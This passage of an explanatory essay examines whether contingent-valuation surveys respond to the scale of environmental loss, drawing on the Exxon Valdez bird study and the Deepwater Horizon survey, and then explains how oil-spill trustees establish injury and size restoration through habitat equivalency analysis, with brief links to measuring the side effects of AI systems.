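In 1992, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch published a second telephone survey. One group said what they would pay for better environmental services in general, then how much of that should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of the preparedness money should go to rescue equipment and personnel. Another group started with disaster preparedness, and a third was asked only about rescue. The table gives the average amounts.

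| What people valued | Started with environmental services | Started with disaster preparedness | Asked only about rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People said they would pay almost nine times as much for rescue equipment and personnel when they considered it alone as when they considered it last. The groups also gave similar amounts for the first good they considered, although those goods differed greatly in size. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for "the moral satisfaction of contributing to public goods" and not for the goods themselves. They called this satisfaction a warm glow, a term they took from the economist James Andreoni.

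Carson replies that theory predicts the fall along the bottom row, and that large falls of this kind may be normal. He also thinks people who heard "environmental services" had little reason to suppose the term included disaster preparedness, so the survey wasn't comparing a whole with its part. The median for rescue was $25, half the median for disaster preparedness, although the averages were closer. With only 66 to 78 people in each group, neither comparison is very precise.

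Andreoni's theory also doesn't fit a tax well. He used the warm glow to explain why people keep donating to causes that the government already funds, and his model includes no warm glow from paying taxes anonymously.

If the warm glow does explain the answers, those answers would be poor evidence that uninformed admirers had an existence preference that the vehicles could frustrate. A person who gives $50 for the satisfaction of helping has that satisfaction once they have paid, whether or not the reef survives.

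### The bird study

The best-known scope test came from research that Exxon funded after the Alaska spill. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The questionnaire described migratory waterfowl dying in oil ponds in the Rocky Mountain states and proposed covering the ponds with wire nets. Shoppers wrote down the most their household would pay for the nets in higher prices. The nets would prevent 2,000 deaths in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. About 400 people, chosen at random, answered each version.

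| Deaths prevented | Description of the share of the population | Mean payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "Much less than 1%" | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | "Less than 1%" | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | "About 2%" | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The median was $25 in all three groups. On average, people would pay only 10 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys were neither valid nor reliable enough for damage assessments in which a company has to pay.

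The study had weaknesses. The questionnaire took 10 to 12 minutes, nearly half the shoppers were in their twenties, and the researchers excluded 29 percent of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or rejected the question. But Desvousges and colleagues were comparing answers across three versions of the questionnaire, not estimating what Americans would pay. They assigned the versions at random, so the unusual sample doesn't explain why the three groups gave such similar answers.

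The descriptions in the second column may explain part of it. If 200,000 birds are about 2 percent of the population, there are roughly 10 million birds, and 2,000 of them are 0.02 percent. A shopper who paid more attention to the percentages than to the numbers would have seen three very small losses. That would make the shoppers' answers more reasonable, but it would still be a problem for the method, because a few words about percentages could keep a hundredfold difference in deaths from affecting the answers.

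David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122. Carson shows how much these averages depend on a few people. Without the two largest answers, they are $54, $62 and $88, which rise with the number of birds. He also finds a statistically significant increase once the test takes account of the expected order. Even so, the average rises only 64 percent from the smallest group of birds to the largest.

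### Diamond and Hausman's argument

In 1994, Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman used results like these to argue that the answers aren't preferences. Their article, a much-cited critique according to the OECD, gives the example of people who would pay about as much to clean up one lake as five lakes that include it. Someone with a real preference for clean lakes and a limited budget to spend on them should not answer this way. Diamond and Hausman also argued that a true valuation shouldn't depend on whether people hear a question alone or among others.

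They accepted that inconsistent answers could come from bad surveys rather than a bad method. To find out which, they proposed looking at every survey that had tested for consistency. The only quantitative tests they knew of were by Kahneman and by researchers working for Exxon, and they complained that the method's defenders had never run comparable ones.

Carson replied that there were over 30 scope tests with separate groups. He also disputed a test by Diamond and colleagues, who asked about three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres and found no significant difference in what people would pay. Their statistical test ignored the order of the sizes. When Carson and Nicholas Flores reanalysed the data by acreage, the amounts people said they would pay rose significantly with size.

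Diamond and Hausman's conclusion also goes further than their evidence. A person can want birds to stop dying in oil ponds without having any idea what 20,000 birds are worth in dollars. Someone who has loved a reef for thirty years clearly cares what happens to it, even if she would name the same sum for that reef and for ten others. Answers that don't vary with the size of the loss are good evidence that people have no stable price in mind. That is a serious problem for a designer who needs a price, but the vehicles may still have frustrated people's preferences.

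### Why payments might rise slowly

Each extra unit can be worth less than the one before. Someone might pay $40 to ensure that at least one reef of a rare kind survives and only $5 more for a second. This is a good explanation for rare things but a poor one for the birds, because even the largest group was only 2 percent of the population, so the last bird saved was about as replaceable as the first.

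People may also value something different from what the researchers had in mind. Carson imagines a plan to buy a habitat that contains five endangered species. Interviewers tell one group that the plan will protect all five and another that it will protect two. The second group may reason that the other three species live there too and will also benefit. Both groups are then valuing the same thing, and the survey appears to fail a scope test. In other surveys, people may treat one reef as a symbol of all reefs, or doubt that the government would deliver the larger plan.

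These surveys produce widely varying figures, contrary to some critics' claim that they all produce one of about $30. Carson cites Florida fishermen who would pay an average of 65 cents for a plan to allow larger catches of one fish, and arthritis patients who would pay $5,000 for a treatment. But these people were valuing their own fishing and health, so their answers are weak evidence about existence value.

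### Eagles, falcons and two kinds of fish

*Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) reported the first survey to follow the NOAA Panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. The survey concerned the pesticide DDT and the industrial chemicals PCBs, which had contaminated the seabed off Southern California and were preventing some animals from reproducing normally. NOAA paid for the survey as part of a damage assessment.

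Interviewers told 1,857 Californians that the contamination affected bald eagles, peregrine falcons and two kinds of fish, all of which would recover naturally in 50 years. They told another 953 people only about the fish and said these would recover in 15 years. In both versions, a plan to cover the contaminated sediment would solve the problem in 5 years, and people voted on whether to pay for it through a one-time state tax.

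| Tax | Share for the plan: birds and fish, 50 years | Share for the plan: fish only, 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| $25 | 46.3% | 24.7% |
| $80 | 32.9% | 17.9% |
| $140 | 26.5% | 14.9% |
| $215 | 22.3% | 10.7% |

These votes imply a mean value of at least $63.24 for the larger problem and at least $34.02 for the smaller one. A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. People who heard about the larger problem also rated it as more serious than the other group rated the smaller one, although neither group knew that another version existed.

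This result is good evidence that people's stated values sometimes respond to the size of a loss. It is less useful for working out what people responded to, because the larger problem affected twice as many species, the two extra species were famous birds of prey, and the harm would last 35 years longer. A designer couldn't use the result to predict what people would pay to protect twice as many fish.

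### How large the response should be

Passing a scope test shows only that respondents put a higher value on the larger good. If people would pay $50.00 for one reef and $50.01 for a hundred, a survey with a large enough sample would detect the extra cent and pass.

The NOAA Panel warned against "inadequate responsiveness" to the size of the damage without saying how much would be adequate. Members of the Panel later said that "plausible" would have been a better word than "adequate". Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, argues that the response should be judged by its economic as well as its statistical significance. He suggests measuring it by scope elasticity, roughly the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the good grows by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 means that willingness to pay rises in proportion to the size of the good,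 and an elasticity of 0 means that it doesn't rise at all.

The table shows this measure for the tests in which only the amount of the good changed. For wilderness, it compares one area with all 57 areas that Diamond and colleagues asked about. The single area has about a tenth of the total acreage. The average payment was $28.54 for that area and $78.90 for all 57.

| Test | Growth in the good | Growth in payments | Scope elasticity |
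|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shoppers | 100 times | 10% | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the two largest answers | 100 times | 64% | 0.11 |
| Wilderness | About 10 times | 176% | 0.44 |

Doubling the damage would raise a penalty by about 1.4 percent with an elasticity of 0.02 and by about 36 percent with an elasticity of 0.44. The larger increase could be enough to change a vehicle's route.

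The right elasticity is hard to determine because it depends on what people care about. Someone who thinks every bird's death is equally bad should have an elasticity close to 1. Someone who only wants the species to survive might reasonably have an elasticity close to 0 until the losses threaten its survival. A book of research largely funded by BP treated 0.20 as the lowest plausible elasticity. Whitehead (2024) calls that cutoff questionable in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, and no single cutoff could suit both people.

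Diamond had earlier tried to derive from economic theory how much stated values should change with the size of the loss. Carson objects that this requires strong assumptions. For the bird study, it meant assuming that people are indifferent between preventing 2,000 birds from dying in oil and adding 2,000 birds to the population some other way. Many people would reject that, especially if they think companies have a duty not to kill birds.

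Reviews of past studies haven't settled whether stated values follow the size of the loss. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, sorted scope tests into passes, failures and mixed results. By Whitehead's account, only a little more than a third passed. Desvousges et al. found only three studies that let them judge whether the response was large enough.

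Whitehead, who wrote some of the reviewed studies, thinks this sorting is superficial. The review counted one of his papers as a pass, but the version he first sent to a journal showed that the result depended on the choice of statistical model. A referee called that analysis "nonsense", and the published paper gave only a model that passed. Another of his papers kept such an analysis, and the review counted it as mixed. His account undermines the review's categories and is also a reason to be cautious about published passes.

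### The adding-up test on rivers and lakes

The 2012 review treated the adding-up test as the way to judge whether a response is adequate. It used the test to criticise a damage assessment, completed by David Chapman and colleagues in 2009, that had passed a scope test. *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016) replied that the critics had misinterpreted the study and that their objections were therefore invalid.

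*An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015) reports a later test that used a version of the same questionnaire. Some people voted on a whole package of improvements to water quality, and others voted on one of its four parts. The average value of the whole package was about $201, while the values of the parts added up to $610. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either people had not answered truthfully or their preferences don't follow standard economic theory.

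The result would be a serious problem for a side-effect measure. If a system damaged a river in four stages, a designer who priced each stage separately would charge about three times as much as one who priced all the damage together, although the river would end up in the same condition.

Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations”*, objects mainly to the design. Desvousges and colleagues describe the four parts as increments, each added to the ones before. But Whitehead says the survey never explicitly told people that the earlier parts were already in place and that they had paid for them. In the five-reef example, this is like asking group C about four reefs by themselves, so the parts can add up to more than the whole without the answers being inconsistent.

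It is unclear whether this explains a threefold gap. A few hundred dollars makes little difference to most household budgets, so having less money left probably isn't the main reason. For the explanation to work, cleaner water in some rivers would have to make people care much less about cleaner water in the rest, which is possible, but Whitehead doesn't show that it happened.

Whitehead also objects that the data are poor. The respondents were volunteers in an online survey, and only 172 of them voted on the whole package, spread over six costs. Support was 61 percent at $45 and 69 percent at $80, although it should fall as the cost rises. When he estimated the values in three other ways, the gap between the parts and the whole was statistically significant in only one.

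Whitehead later admitted that the published version of this argument was wrong to test whether the values differ by checking whether two ranges of uncertainty overlapped. His corrected range for the whole package runs from $234 to $2,062. The parts come to $1,114 by the same method, so he still says the data pass the adding-up test. But that range is wide enough to be consistent with many other totals. The survey therefore doesn't show that values add up, and its failure by the original method is weak evidence that they don't.

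Whitehead says BP funded Desvousges and colleagues to discredit the method after the Deepwater Horizon spill. Whitehead himself had worked on a damage assessment of the same spill for the state of Florida. He also notes that the adding-up condition has been hard to meet in laboratory experiments, even with ordinary market goods. If so, the problem extends beyond existence value, but a designer who adds up many separate values would still have to deal with it.

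### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The largest survey of this kind followed the April 20, 2010 blowout at BP's Deepwater Horizon drilling platform, which released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. State and federal officials responsible for the Gulf's natural resources commissioned the survey, under NOAA's guidance. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) reports that the work began in May 2010, while oil was still flowing, and quotes Carson, one of the project's leaders, calling it the biggest research project ever in environmental economics. The team also included Kevin Boyle, who had worked on the bird study.

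The researchers spent more than three years designing and testing the questionnaire. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face. The sample covered households with at least one English-speaking adult in the 48 contiguous states, and the response rate was 48 percent. The researchers also surveyed 1,492 people from households that had not completed an interview, to check whether they differed from the people interviewed.

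Every address in the sample received a letter from the Department of Commerce explaining that the study mattered for policy. Interviewers also went over the letter before they started, to make the survey consequential. They then described the Gulf before the spill, the damage and how long each resource would take to recover. They said another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government acted.

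The proposed plan was to drill a relief well at the same time as each original well. After the 2010 blowout, it took about three months to stop the oil, because nobody had a relief well ready. With one already drilled, stopping the oil could take days. Interviewers said the plan would completely prevent the injuries they had described. Each person voted on it once, at a one-time tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435.

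For the scope test, the researchers randomly assigned people to hear about one of two sets of injuries. The smaller set consisted of oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The larger set added injuries to bottlenose dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| Tax | Share for the plan, smaller set | Share for the plan, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
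| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

The lowest averages consistent with the votes are $136 per household for the smaller set and $153 for the larger. The sample represented 112,647,215 households, so the total is $17.2 billion for the larger set and, by the same calculation, about $15.3 billion for the smaller.

These totals depend heavily on people who accepted the highest tax. About 28 percent of those who heard the larger set would pay $435, and they contribute roughly $120 of the $153. Some of them might have paid much more, which is one reason the researchers call the figure a lower bound.

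The votes pass two tests of consistency. Support falls each time the tax rises, and at every tax it is higher for the larger set of injuries. The researchers confirmed both patterns statistically. The river and lake survey had failed the simpler of the two tests, so the comparison suggests that careful design and large samples make answers more consistent.

But people would pay only $17 more for the larger set, an increase of 12.5 percent, and the difference is just 1.8 or so times its standard error. The researchers argue that standard economic theory, with few added assumptions, predicts which amount should be larger but not by how much. They are right, so the theory also can't show whether $17 is too little. Some people who heard only about birds and marshes may have assumed that so much oil would harm dolphins too. If so, they were already voting to protect dolphins, which would make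 the gap smaller than it should be.

The survey didn't include an adding-up test, in which researchers would tell a third group that a plan to prevent the smaller set of injuries was already in place and paid for, then ask them to vote on preventing the rest. If people's values add up, that group should be willing to pay about $17. If they would pay $100, the $17.2 billion estimate would depend on which question the researchers asked.

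The two versions also differed in the kinds of injury they described. Nobody voted on preventing twice as many bird deaths or protecting twice as much marsh, so the votes don't test the kind of change that gave poor results with the shoppers in Georgia. The figures also combine use and non-use value, since some respondents visit the Gulf's beaches or fish there.

The larger set included deep-water corals, which hardly any respondent would have seen. But the extra $17 covers the corals together with dolphins, snails, young fish and sea turtles, so the survey gives no separate value for the corals.

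## How oil-spill assessments establish unseen injury and repair it

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, researchers working for government officials filmed the seabed and sampled the sediment to show that oil had damaged deep-water corals. The officials also commissioned a survey, but they did not need it to establish this damage. US law separates what a spill damaged from what the damage is worth in money, and officials can settle the first question without asking people how much they care about coral.

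### Injury under the Oil Pollution Act

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 requires the company responsible for a spill to pay for cleaning it up, assessing the harm and restoring what the oil damaged. Officials called trustees, who come from federal and state agencies and Indian tribes, make the claim on the public's behalf. If they follow a procedure that NOAA wrote, now in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1996), a court presumes their assessment is correct and the company has to show otherwise. This reverses the burden of proof that the NOAA Panel recommended for surveys.

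The central term is injury, which means an "observable or measurable adverse change in a natural resource" or an impairment of its services. Services include what one resource does for another, so a coral that shelters small fish provides a service even if nobody ever catches the fish. Suppose a tanker spills oil near a remote reef. The trustees would then take these steps:

1. They estimate the baseline, which is the condition the reef would have been in without the spill. They can use old records of the reef or compare it with similar reefs that the oil missed.
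2. They show that the oil reached the reef, and by what route. Contact alone may not be an injury, as when an oyster has traces of oil in its tissue. But oil can injure a bird that never touches it, by killing the fish the bird eats.
3. They establish what changed, such as deaths, disease or failed reproduction, and measure how severe the change is, how large an area it covers and how long it lasts.
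4. They estimate how long the reef would take to return to its baseline without help.
5. They plan the restoration. Primary restoration returns the reef to its baseline, and sometimes means leaving it to recover naturally. Compensatory restoration makes up for the services lost in the meantime.

The first four steps can give the same result for a famous reef and an obscure one. Several AI side-effect measures use the same kind of baseline.

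People's opinions still matter when trustees decide what to study. Crushing a pebble measurably changes a natural resource, since the legal definition includes land, but no trustee would spend money assessing that change. Someone has to judge that a change is adverse and that the resource is important enough to justify the cost of an assessment. The rule directs trustees to consider which resources are "of concern" but doesn't specify whose concern.

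The Act probably would not apply to the company with the seabed vehicles. It covers only harm from oil to resources that a government owns, manages or otherwise controls, which would seem to exclude a ridge in international waters. However, NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995) describes how trustees assess damage under other laws, including damage from ships that run aground. A ship that runs onto a coral reef does much the same damage as the vehicles did.

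### From bodies found to birds killed

Nobody ever finds most of the birds that a large oil spill kills. Some sink or drift out to sea, scavengers eat others, and searchers walk past some of the rest. Researchers therefore start with the bodies they have and correct for those they are likely to have missed. In simplified form:

birds killed = oil-killed bodies found ÷ (share that reach shore × share that last until a search × share that searchers notice)

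Suppose searchers find 1,200 dead birds, 200 of which died naturally. If 40 percent of the birds killed by oil drift ashore, half of those last until a search, and searchers notice 80 percent of the ones that remain, they find 16 percent of the birds the oil killed. Dividing the other 1,000 birds by 0.16 gives an estimate of 6,250 deaths. If only 20 percent drift ashore, the estimate doubles to 12,500.

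The share of dead birds that drifts ashore is difficult to measure. After the Exxon Valdez spill, researchers killed 219 seabirds, soaked them in oil, put them into Prince William Sound and tracked where they went. *Natural Resources Damage Assessment* (1991), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, calls this the most controversial part of the seabird study. *Direct Seabird Mortality*, which models deaths from the same spill, estimates how many bodies washed up between searchers' visits. It also fits a Weibull curve to the drift data, as Carson and colleagues did with people's votes on the escort ships.

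Interviewers in the Alaska survey told people that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds and that scientists estimated the number killed at 75,000 to 150,000, or roughly three to seven for every body found. Most other estimates were higher. The US Fish and Wildlife Service put the total at 90,000 to 270,000, according to *Exxon Spill Killed as Many as 270,000 Birds, Report Says* in the Los Angeles Times. A few months later, Piatt and Lensink (1990), in *Immediate impact of the 'Exxon Valdez' oil spill on marine birds*, estimated 100,000 to 300,000. They noted that searchers had collected another 7,000 bodies between August and mid-October 1989, but that most seemed to have died of natural causes.

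In *How many seabirds were killed by the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill?*, Piatt and Ford (1996) estimated that the spill killed about 250,000 seabirds, but they were confident only that the true number was between 100,000 and 690,000. The top of that range is almost seven times the bottom. The averages from the Alaska survey differed by a factor of only about three, so counting dead birds is not obviously more precise than asking people about money.

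But researchers can check an estimate of deaths in a way that nobody has found for existence value. Piatt and Ford also compared counts of birds at breeding colonies before and after the spill and got a similar figure, although the counts were even less certain than the drift data. Better drift studies or more regular counts could narrow the range after the next spill.

Baselines are also disputed. About three quarters of the bodies that Piatt and Lensink could identify were murres, a kind of diving seabird, and murre numbers stayed low in some places after the spill. Piatt and Anderson (1996), in *Response of common murres to the Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, found that seabirds in the region had been changing their diet since the 1970s. Many birds and marine mammals had shown signs of food shortage before and after the spill, inside and outside the oiled area. Piatt and Anderson concluded that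 the data could not separate the spill's long-term effect on murres from a natural response to a changing ocean. Using the 1970s murre population as a baseline might therefore have made Exxon pay for birds that would have disappeared anyway.

Scientists also disagreed about when birds had recovered, which matters because an assessment that dates recovery too early will leave out later losses. In one study, the spill was still hurting over 50 percent of bird species in the Sound in 1989 and 9 percent by 1991. The toxicologist Michael Fry told the magazine American Birds that he had no problem with the study but had trouble with its author's interpretations.

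### Birds, turtles and corals in the Gulf

The assessment of the Deepwater Horizon spill was much larger, with about 20,000 field trips and more than 100,000 samples. The Deepwater Horizon Trustees' *Plan for Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Natural Resource Injury Restoration* (2016) summarises the results, and *Overview of avian toxicity studies* (2017) gives the number of birds collected during the spill.

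| Resource | What people saw or collected | What the trustees estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | More than 8,500 dead or impaired birds | 51,600 to 84,500 deaths, plus 4,600 to 17,900 chicks whose parents died |
| Larger sea turtles | Nearly 1,800 turtles of all sizes, seen from boats and planes | 4,900 to 7,600 deaths |
| Small young sea turtles | Included in the same surveys | 55,000 to 160,000 deaths |
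| Deep seabed | Damaged corals and animals, and oil in the sediment | More than 770 square miles injured around the well |

The trustees used different models for different groups of birds. Near the shore, they corrected the count of bodies found up to the end of September 2010. *Quantification of Nearshore Avian Mortality* (Industrial Economics, 2015) describes this model and a factor for birds lost at sea. For the next six months, the trustees used sightings of live oiled birds and the chance that such birds would die. Farther offshore, they estimated deaths from where the birds and the oil overlapped.

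The trustees describe their bird figures as underestimates, because birds also died in marshes and on nesting islands that they couldn't fully search. To supplement the modelled deaths, Wallace and Ritter (2015) estimated how many birds the oil might have reached in Louisiana's marshes.

Audubon's *More Than One Million Birds Died During Deepwater Horizon Disaster* reports a rival estimate more than eleven times the trustees' highest estimate for birds other than chicks. It cites research on birds' exposure to oil offshore and on the sampling of bodies. Much of the disagreement is about how many birds died where nobody could find them. When oil spills close to land, scientists can drop chicken carcasses into the water and count how many wash up. But the Deepwater Horizon well was about 50 miles offshore. An Audubon scientist guessed that a carcass dropped that far out would never reach land,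 which would leave estimates of deaths there almost entirely dependent on assumptions.

Audubon reported that BP was trying to discredit studies that showed harm. When the trustees published their draft, BP said that it had played no part in preparing the plan and took no position on it, according to VICE News' *The Federal Government Says Billions of Animals Died From the BP Disaster*. BP did take part in some of the research, since the trustees mention more than 40 open-water studies that they carried out in cooperation with the company.

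The corals are the closest real case to the reef that the vehicles crushed. The well was about a mile below the surface, so hardly anyone would ever have seen the corals around it. In 2010, researchers photographed one colony covered in residue from the spill. By 2011 small animals called hydroids were growing on it, and in 2012 it began to lose branches. Tests confirmed oil from the well in sediment more than 35 miles away. Some of the corals that the spill killed were hundreds of years old, and the trustees expect recovery to take decades to centuries. The trustees could establish all this whether or not anyone had cared about the corals beforehand.

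The trustees found injury across just over 4 square miles of the shallower reefs at the edge of the continental shelf, but they could not tell whether the oil had harmed a further 97 square miles around those reefs. This is ordinary scientific uncertainty, and another survey of the seabed might reduce it.

More data is less help in deciding what to count. The trustees estimated that the oil killed 2 to 5 trillion newly hatched fish, yet they detected no widespread change in the Gulf's fish populations, although they could not rule one out. How bad this is depends on whether people care about each animal or only about the species, as with the birds in the Georgia survey. The trustees usually measured deaths and ill health rather than changes in population, because populations vary so much from year to year that even a large loss is hard to detect.

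### Why NOAA turned from money to restoration

NOAA's 1994 proposal for the oil-spill rule would have let trustees use contingent valuation to calculate damages in dollars. After many people objected, NOAA published a different proposal in 1995 and a final rule in 1996. NOAA explains in *Natural Resource Damage Assessments* (1996) that, under the final rule, companies must pay for restoration that gives the public as much value as it lost, rather than pay the value of the loss itself.

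Suppose again that 90 million households would each pay $5 to save the reef, or $450 million in all. Restoring another damaged reef would be worth as much to them and would cost $20 million. The company would owe $450 million under the old approach, but only $20 million plus the cost of the assessment under the 1996 rule.

This approach also makes it less important to decide who has lost something. If only the 900,000 informed admirers count, the loss falls to $4.5 million, but the value of restoring the second reef falls by the same proportion, so the company still has to restore one reef for $20 million. Counting uninformed admirers or strangers as well raises the loss and the value of the restoration by the same proportion, as long as every group values the second reef as much as the first. But fishers who work above the first reef, for example, might get nothing from a second one 500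 miles away.

NOAA had legal and practical reasons for the change. The Act already required trustees to spend what they recovered on restoring or replacing resources, and the *Ohio* decision had supported claims for restoration costs. NOAA also expected that a public plan, drawn up with the company, would lead to faster restoration and fewer lawsuits. Companies had a financial reason to like the change. In the 2000 version of *Money, Who Needs It?* (2002), a paper on whether restoration can replace money in assessing damage, Flores and Thacher point out that even $2 per household adds up to a very large sum across the United States.

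The rule still lets trustees use surveys when the available restoration would provide something different from what the public lost. To compare the two, trustees can leave out money and ask people to choose between amounts of the old resource and the new one. If valuing the replacement would take too long or cost too much, trustees can estimate the lost value in dollars and spend that amount on restoration, in which case the company again pays the value of the loss.

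The rule's definition of value includes what people get from knowing that a resource will be there for future generations, so non-use value still counts in principle. But Tomasi, in *Considering Environmental Justice in Natural Resource Damage Assessment*, writes that trustees rarely put a money value on non-use services because doing so is controversial. They usually calculate an amount of habitat instead.

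### Habitat equivalency analysis

The calculation they use is habitat equivalency analysis. It finds the area of new habitat whose services will equal the services that the public lost while the old habitat was damaged. NOAA's formula comes to this, with some details left out:

new area = injured area × (V_old ÷ V_new) × (Σ loss_t ÷ (1 + r)^t) ÷ (Σ gain_t ÷ (1 + r)^t)

Here loss_t is the share of the injured habitat's normal services that is lost in year t, and gain_t is the share that each hectare of new habitat adds in that year. V_old and V_new are the values of a year's services from a hectare of the injured habitat and a hectare of the new habitat. The discount rate r makes later services count for less, on the assumption that people would rather have a resource now than later. The standard version sets V_old equal to V_new, so the values cancel out.

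Suppose a spill removes all the services of 100 hectares for five years, numbered 0 to 4, after which the habitat recovers completely. Replacement habitat gives full services from year 5 to year 24, and the discount rate is 3 percent. The loss is

100 × (1 + 1/1.03 + 1/1.03² + 1/1.03³ + 1/1.03⁴) ≈ 472 discounted hectare-years

A discounted hectare-year is one year's full services from one hectare, adjusted for when they arrive. Each new hectare provides

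1/1.03⁵ + 1/1.03⁶ + … + 1/1.03²⁴ ≈ 13.2 discounted hectare-years

The company therefore owes 472 ÷ 13.2, or about 36 hectares. That is much less than 100, because the new habitat provides services for twenty years and the old habitat lost them for only five. Without discounting, the company would owe 25 hectares. At a rate of 7 percent it would owe about 54, because the benefits come later than the losses, so a higher rate reduces them more. NOAA recommends 3 percent unless trustees can justify another rate.

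In NOAA's example, a 20-acre marsh loses half its services to oil. After two years, workers have replanted it, and it recovers steadily over the next eight. A poor marsh nearby, the replacement site, already provides 25 percent of normal services. Restoring it raises that to 100 percent over ten years, so only the extra 75 percent counts. Because the improvement is permanent, each restored acre gains 21.015 discounted acre-years. The injured marsh lost 55.106 discounted acre-years, so the company must restore 2.62 acres.

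The same method works for animals. Hampton and Zafonte describe measuring a loss in bird-years as well as acre-years, and enlarging a project until its benefits equal the loss. The company then has to pay for that project, so the amount it owes can be based on an estimate of how many birds died, without anyone putting a price on a bird.

Discounting makes the permanent loss of a reef count as only slightly worse than its loss for a hundred years. If the 100 hectares provided no services for a century and then recovered fully, the company would owe about 246 hectares of the same replacement habitat. If they never recovered, it would owe about 260. Many of the reef's admirers would surely see a larger difference, since a reef lost for a century eventually comes back.

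### What the hectares leave out

Setting V_old equal to V_new assumes that people value a hectare of new habitat as much as a hectare of the old. NOAA says the analysis accounts for non-use services because habitat provides them to people along with other services. But this is right only if non-use value follows whatever the trustees measure, which in the marsh example is the density of grass shrimp. If admirers of an old reef would value a new one half as much per hectare, the company would owe about 71 hectares instead of 36. To find out how much they would value the new reef, trustees would have to ask people, which brings back most of the problems of contingent valuation.

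The method also fails for things that have no replacement. NOAA requires the loss and the gain to be small enough not to change the value of each unit. Its example is salmon, which are worth more per pound when the catch has failed. Likewise, if the vehicles crushed one of 10,000 similar reefs, another hectare elsewhere might be a fair replacement, but no number of hectares of another kind would bring back the last reef of its kind.

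Whether a replacement satisfies an existence preference depends on what the person wanted. Someone who wants the ocean to contain healthy coral may lose little if the company restores an equal area elsewhere. But a person who has loved this particular reef for thirty years still doesn't have what they wanted, however good the new habitat is.

The choice of unit can matter even more than the formula. Suppose the company offers to sink concrete blocks on the seabed. If the trustees measure services by the number of fish, and the blocks attract as many fish as the coral did, 36 hectares of blocks could be enough. If they measure living coral, no area of blocks would be enough, because the blocks provide none. The unit also affects the area required if fish return to the injured reef after 5 years but coral takes 50. If the trustees measure living coral, and it is entirely missing for those 50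 years, the company would have to provide about 200 hectares of new coral.

According to a technical note from ERDC, the US Army Corps of Engineers' research centre, earlier rules about how much habitat to restore often rested on value judgements and so varied widely. Habitat equivalency analysis makes the arithmetic consistent, but choosing to count fish rather than coral is still a value judgement, and it is harder to notice in a table of hectare-years than in a question about money.

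Flores and Thacher raise another objection that applies even when trustees choose a sensible unit. People differ in how much new habitat would make up for the old, but everyone gets the same new habitat, so any amount leaves some people better off than before the spill and others worse off. For example, suppose Carla would need 20 new hectares to be fully compensated, and each hectare is worth $1 to her. Dev would need 60, and each is worth $3 to him. If the trustees provide the average, 40 hectares, Carla gains $20 and Dev loses $60, so together they are $40 worse off. Their gains and losses balance only at 50 hectares.

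Trustees who measured preferences only in hectares would not discover this, because they would know that Carla needs 20 hectares and Dev needs 60 but not how much each hectare matters to them. Flores and Thacher conclude that trustees cannot judge whether restoration is adequate without measuring value in money. Their argument is convincing if the aim is to compensate people. It is a weaker objection to measuring in hectares if the aim is also to repair the environment, and the rule says that restoration should make "the environment and public whole". Even if a government owed the corals' recovery to nobody in particular, it could still want to know how many hectares that recovery takes.

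### The BP settlement and restoration since 2016

On April 4, 2016, a federal court approved a settlement in which BP agreed to pay $8.1 billion to restore the Gulf's natural resources. That includes $1 billion the company had already committed to early projects. BP also agreed to pay up to $700 million more for conditions the trustees did not yet know about.

The trustees did put a dollar value on one loss. They estimated that people missed more than 16 million days of fishing, boating and visiting beaches, and valued those days at $693.2 million, based partly on how far people normally travel for such trips. But the $8.1 billion total was negotiated. The trustees accepted it because they judged it sufficient for the injuries and the restoration needed, and because they wanted to avoid the delay and uncertainty of a trial. The total cannot be a simple sum of project costs, because their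 plan divides the money among 13 types of restoration, including one for deep-sea habitats, and leaves most individual projects for later.

It also didn't come from the survey that valued the injuries at $17.2 billion. The $8.8 billion available for natural resources is about half of that figure. This doesn't show that the settlement was too small, since restoration can cost less than the value it provides. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the survey's researchers took some comfort in how close their figure was to the $20.8 billion BP agreed to pay under the whole settlement. That comparison is too generous, because the larger sum also covers penalties and economic claims.

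Restoration is still under way. The conservation group Audubon reports in *Sixteen Years Later, Gulf Birds are Still Recovering from Deepwater Horizon* that all five Gulf states have large projects, many of which help species the oil injured. Audubon sees significant progress but says there is more to do, partly because some of these birds were already in decline and face other changes in their environment. The trustees had estimated that, without restoration, recovery would take 39 years for the bottlenose dolphins of Barataria Bay and 69 years for the Gulf's Bryde's whales. It is too early to say whether any restoration has worked for corals that had lived for centuries.

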